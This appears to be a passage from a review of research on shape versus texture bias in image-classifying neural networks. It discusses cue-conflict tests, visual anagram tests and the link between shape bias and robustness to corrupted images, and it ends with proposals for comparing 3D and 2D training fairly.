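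People find the textures hard to identify too. Kim and colleagues measured how well 88 participants agreed about what each cue showed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. People's 96% shape bias may therefore be partly due to textures they could not name. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out that participants in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed each category's shape, which might have favoured shape answers.

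In cue-conflict images, texture fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that masking the background gave ordinary ImageNet-trained CNNs a shape bias of 66%. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination* likewise found that shape bias rose in every model as the background texture faded. Masking removes an unfair advantage for texture, but it also makes the object's outline stand out. People chose shape even with the background in place, so they still differ from networks, though the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers make the images.

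Kim and colleagues proposed testing shape and texture separately. Some of their images show objects such as clocks by shape alone, and others show things such as strawberries by texture alone. A network scores 1 for an image if the correct label is its first choice, 1/2 if it is the second and 1/100 if it is the hundredth. The network's sensitivity to a cue is its average score on the images that show only that cue.

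On this measure, ResNet-50 showed almost no preference between shape and texture, and adversarial training did not significantly change the balance. On the cue-conflict test, by contrast, adversarially trained networks had shown a much stronger shape bias.

The new measure is better for testing whether a network can use a cue than for testing which cue it follows when both are present, because it never presents conflicting cues from different categories. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their shape images may not capture 3D geometry or the effects of viewpoint.

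### Visual anagrams

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For instance, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produces both pictures together. At each step, it calculates one change to the patches that would make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another that would make the second look more like an elephant, then combines the two changes.

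A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, from nine possible categories. Guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. A network that ignored the arrangement of the patches would give both pictures the same answer and never succeed. The pictures also differ along the borders where patches meet, but those differences don't seem to be enough to classify both reliably, since BagNets, which use only small areas of a picture, got at most 5.5% of pairs right.

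The anagram test separates networks that score similarly on other measures. A ViT-B/16 trained on class labels scores 76.4% on ImageNet, and a SigLIP encoder of the same size, trained to match images with captions, scores 75.0%. On the anagram pairs, however, the label-trained network scored 23.6% and SigLIP 77.8%. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Training on stylised images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias considerably but barely changed the anagram score. Networks can evidently rely less on texture without becoming much better at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

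The best scores came from vision transformers, both DINOv2, which learned from photographs alone, and networks trained on captions, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. The strongest approached human performance. Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in a DINOv2 model that named 61.1% of pairs. Its score fell greatly when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with nearby patches, but changed little when they could exchange it only with distant ones. DINOv2 therefore appears to combine information from distant parts of the object.

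The comparison doesn't show that the training tasks are responsible. DINOv2 learned from 142 million photographs, about a hundred times as many as in ImageNet. The anagrams also look like paintings, which are more common in large web collections. Unfamiliar style can't explain everything, since networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet had seen painted textures and still did poorly. The published scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test has 72 pairs. A score near 60% would then have a margin of error of about 11 points, so small differences between networks could be due to chance.

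None of the model families in the study learned from depth, video or several views, so a network can become good at recognising whole objects without those signals. But the anagram test measures recognition of how parts are arranged in one flat picture. DINOv2 does well on that test, yet it scored close to chance when it had to match 3D shapes across viewpoints without help from texture. The two tasks require different abilities, and 3D training seems more likely to improve recognition across viewpoints.

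### Whether shape bias causes robustness

Networks with a strong shape bias are often more robust, but the same training could be producing both. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* tested this with six versions of a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes. The researchers trained them on photographs, edge drawings, repainted versions of either, and combinations of these. Every version was also trained on ordinary photographs at some stage. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from them, and accuracy on corrupted photographs.

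| Training images besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8 |
| Edge drawings, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0 |

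Training on edge drawings more than tripled the shape bias but slightly reduced robustness. The most robust network had a lower shape bias than any other except the one trained only on photographs. The study measured shape bias by the number of shape answers, which ranks edge drawings above repainted photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order. By either measure, shape bias is a poor guide to robustness. The study's explanation is that varied styles make a network robust, with shape bias as a by-product.

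Another experiment in the same study adjusted only the few parameters that rescale the ordinary network's internal signals. Adjusting them on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network apparently already contained useful shape features but gave them little weight.

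In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained 39 ResNet-50 networks, each on photographs altered in a different way. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but worse on noise and blur. Part of the link between shape bias and the style results is automatic, because one of the five style tests uses the same cue-conflict images that are used to calculate shape bias.

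Darkening the photographs improved robustness more than any other alteration. The second best, stretching different parts of the picture by different amounts, raised average accuracy on altered images from 38.9% to 43.0%. Golpayegani and colleagues compare this stretching to seeing an object from different angles, though stretching a flat picture can't reveal a hidden surface.

Using both shape and texture may matter more for robustness than preferring one. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each photograph. One removed texture by smoothing the areas between edges, and the other destroyed shape by filling irregular cells with random pieces of the picture. They averaged a network's accuracy on the two versions and divided by its accuracy on the originals. Across 43 classifiers, this number predicted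 robustness better than shape bias did. For example, ConvNeXt-L has a lower shape bias than RegNetY (0.35 against 0.46) but is more robust (0.78 against 0.71).

Others still argue that relying on shape makes networks more robust. In *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) laid an edge drawing of one object over a scrambled photograph of another and trained networks to name the object in the drawing. This training lowered a ResNet-50's error score on corrupted images from 75.0 to 58.5 and slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also found that networks that devoted more of their representation to shape were more robust.

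However, in their own results, robustness changed without a matching change in shape answers. A rival method that used style transfer had almost the same accuracy as theirs on cue-conflict images, 21.4%, but a corruption error of 67.5. The overlaid drawings also add clutter to the training images, and learning to ignore clutter could itself make a network robust.

Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment raised OpenCLIP's shape bias to the human level but made the network less accurate on altered images, so a higher shape-bias score doesn't by itself make a network more robust. The ability to recognise whole objects might make networks more robust, since anagram scores had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise across the networks Doshi and colleagues tested, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. But larger training collections could improve both anagram scores and robustness, and the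 study did not vary one factor at a time.

### Comparing 3D and 2D training fairly

To show what 3D signals add, researchers would have to compare networks that differ only in those signals, with the same architecture, size, training images, amount of training and type of classifier on top. They would also have to run the same tests on each network, including cue-conflict images with shape and texture answers counted separately, visual anagrams, corrupted photographs, error consistency and matching across large changes in viewpoint. The closest studies meet only some of these conditions.

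O'Connell and colleagues trained closely matched autoencoders that differed mainly in whether they learned to redraw an object from the original viewpoint or a new one. But the researchers did not test shape bias or robustness to corruption.

For recognition, the closest test is 3D-Prior's comparison of decoders, but it isolates the effect of an explicit 3D model, not that of depth itself, and it did not measure error consistency. The VITO team compared their network with other ResNet-50s on both robustness and error consistency, but those networks had learned from different pictures. One control did learn contrastively from the same video collection as VITO, but the team tested it only on segmentation.

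Höfling and colleagues compared 26 ResNet-50s with brain scans. These networks are the best matched in data and architecture, since they learned different tasks from the same indoor pictures. Researchers could freeze them, train the same simple classifier on each and measure shape bias, robustness and error consistency. The main difficulty is that indoor pictures contain few bears or trucks, so low accuracy could hide differences in how the networks recognise objects.

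A design like Chang Ortega and colleagues' could avoid that problem. Networks could be trained on the same everyday photographs, with a weight like their α controlling the balance between naming objects and predicting depth. If learning depth leads a network to rely on shape, it should give more shape answers as depth prediction gets more weight.
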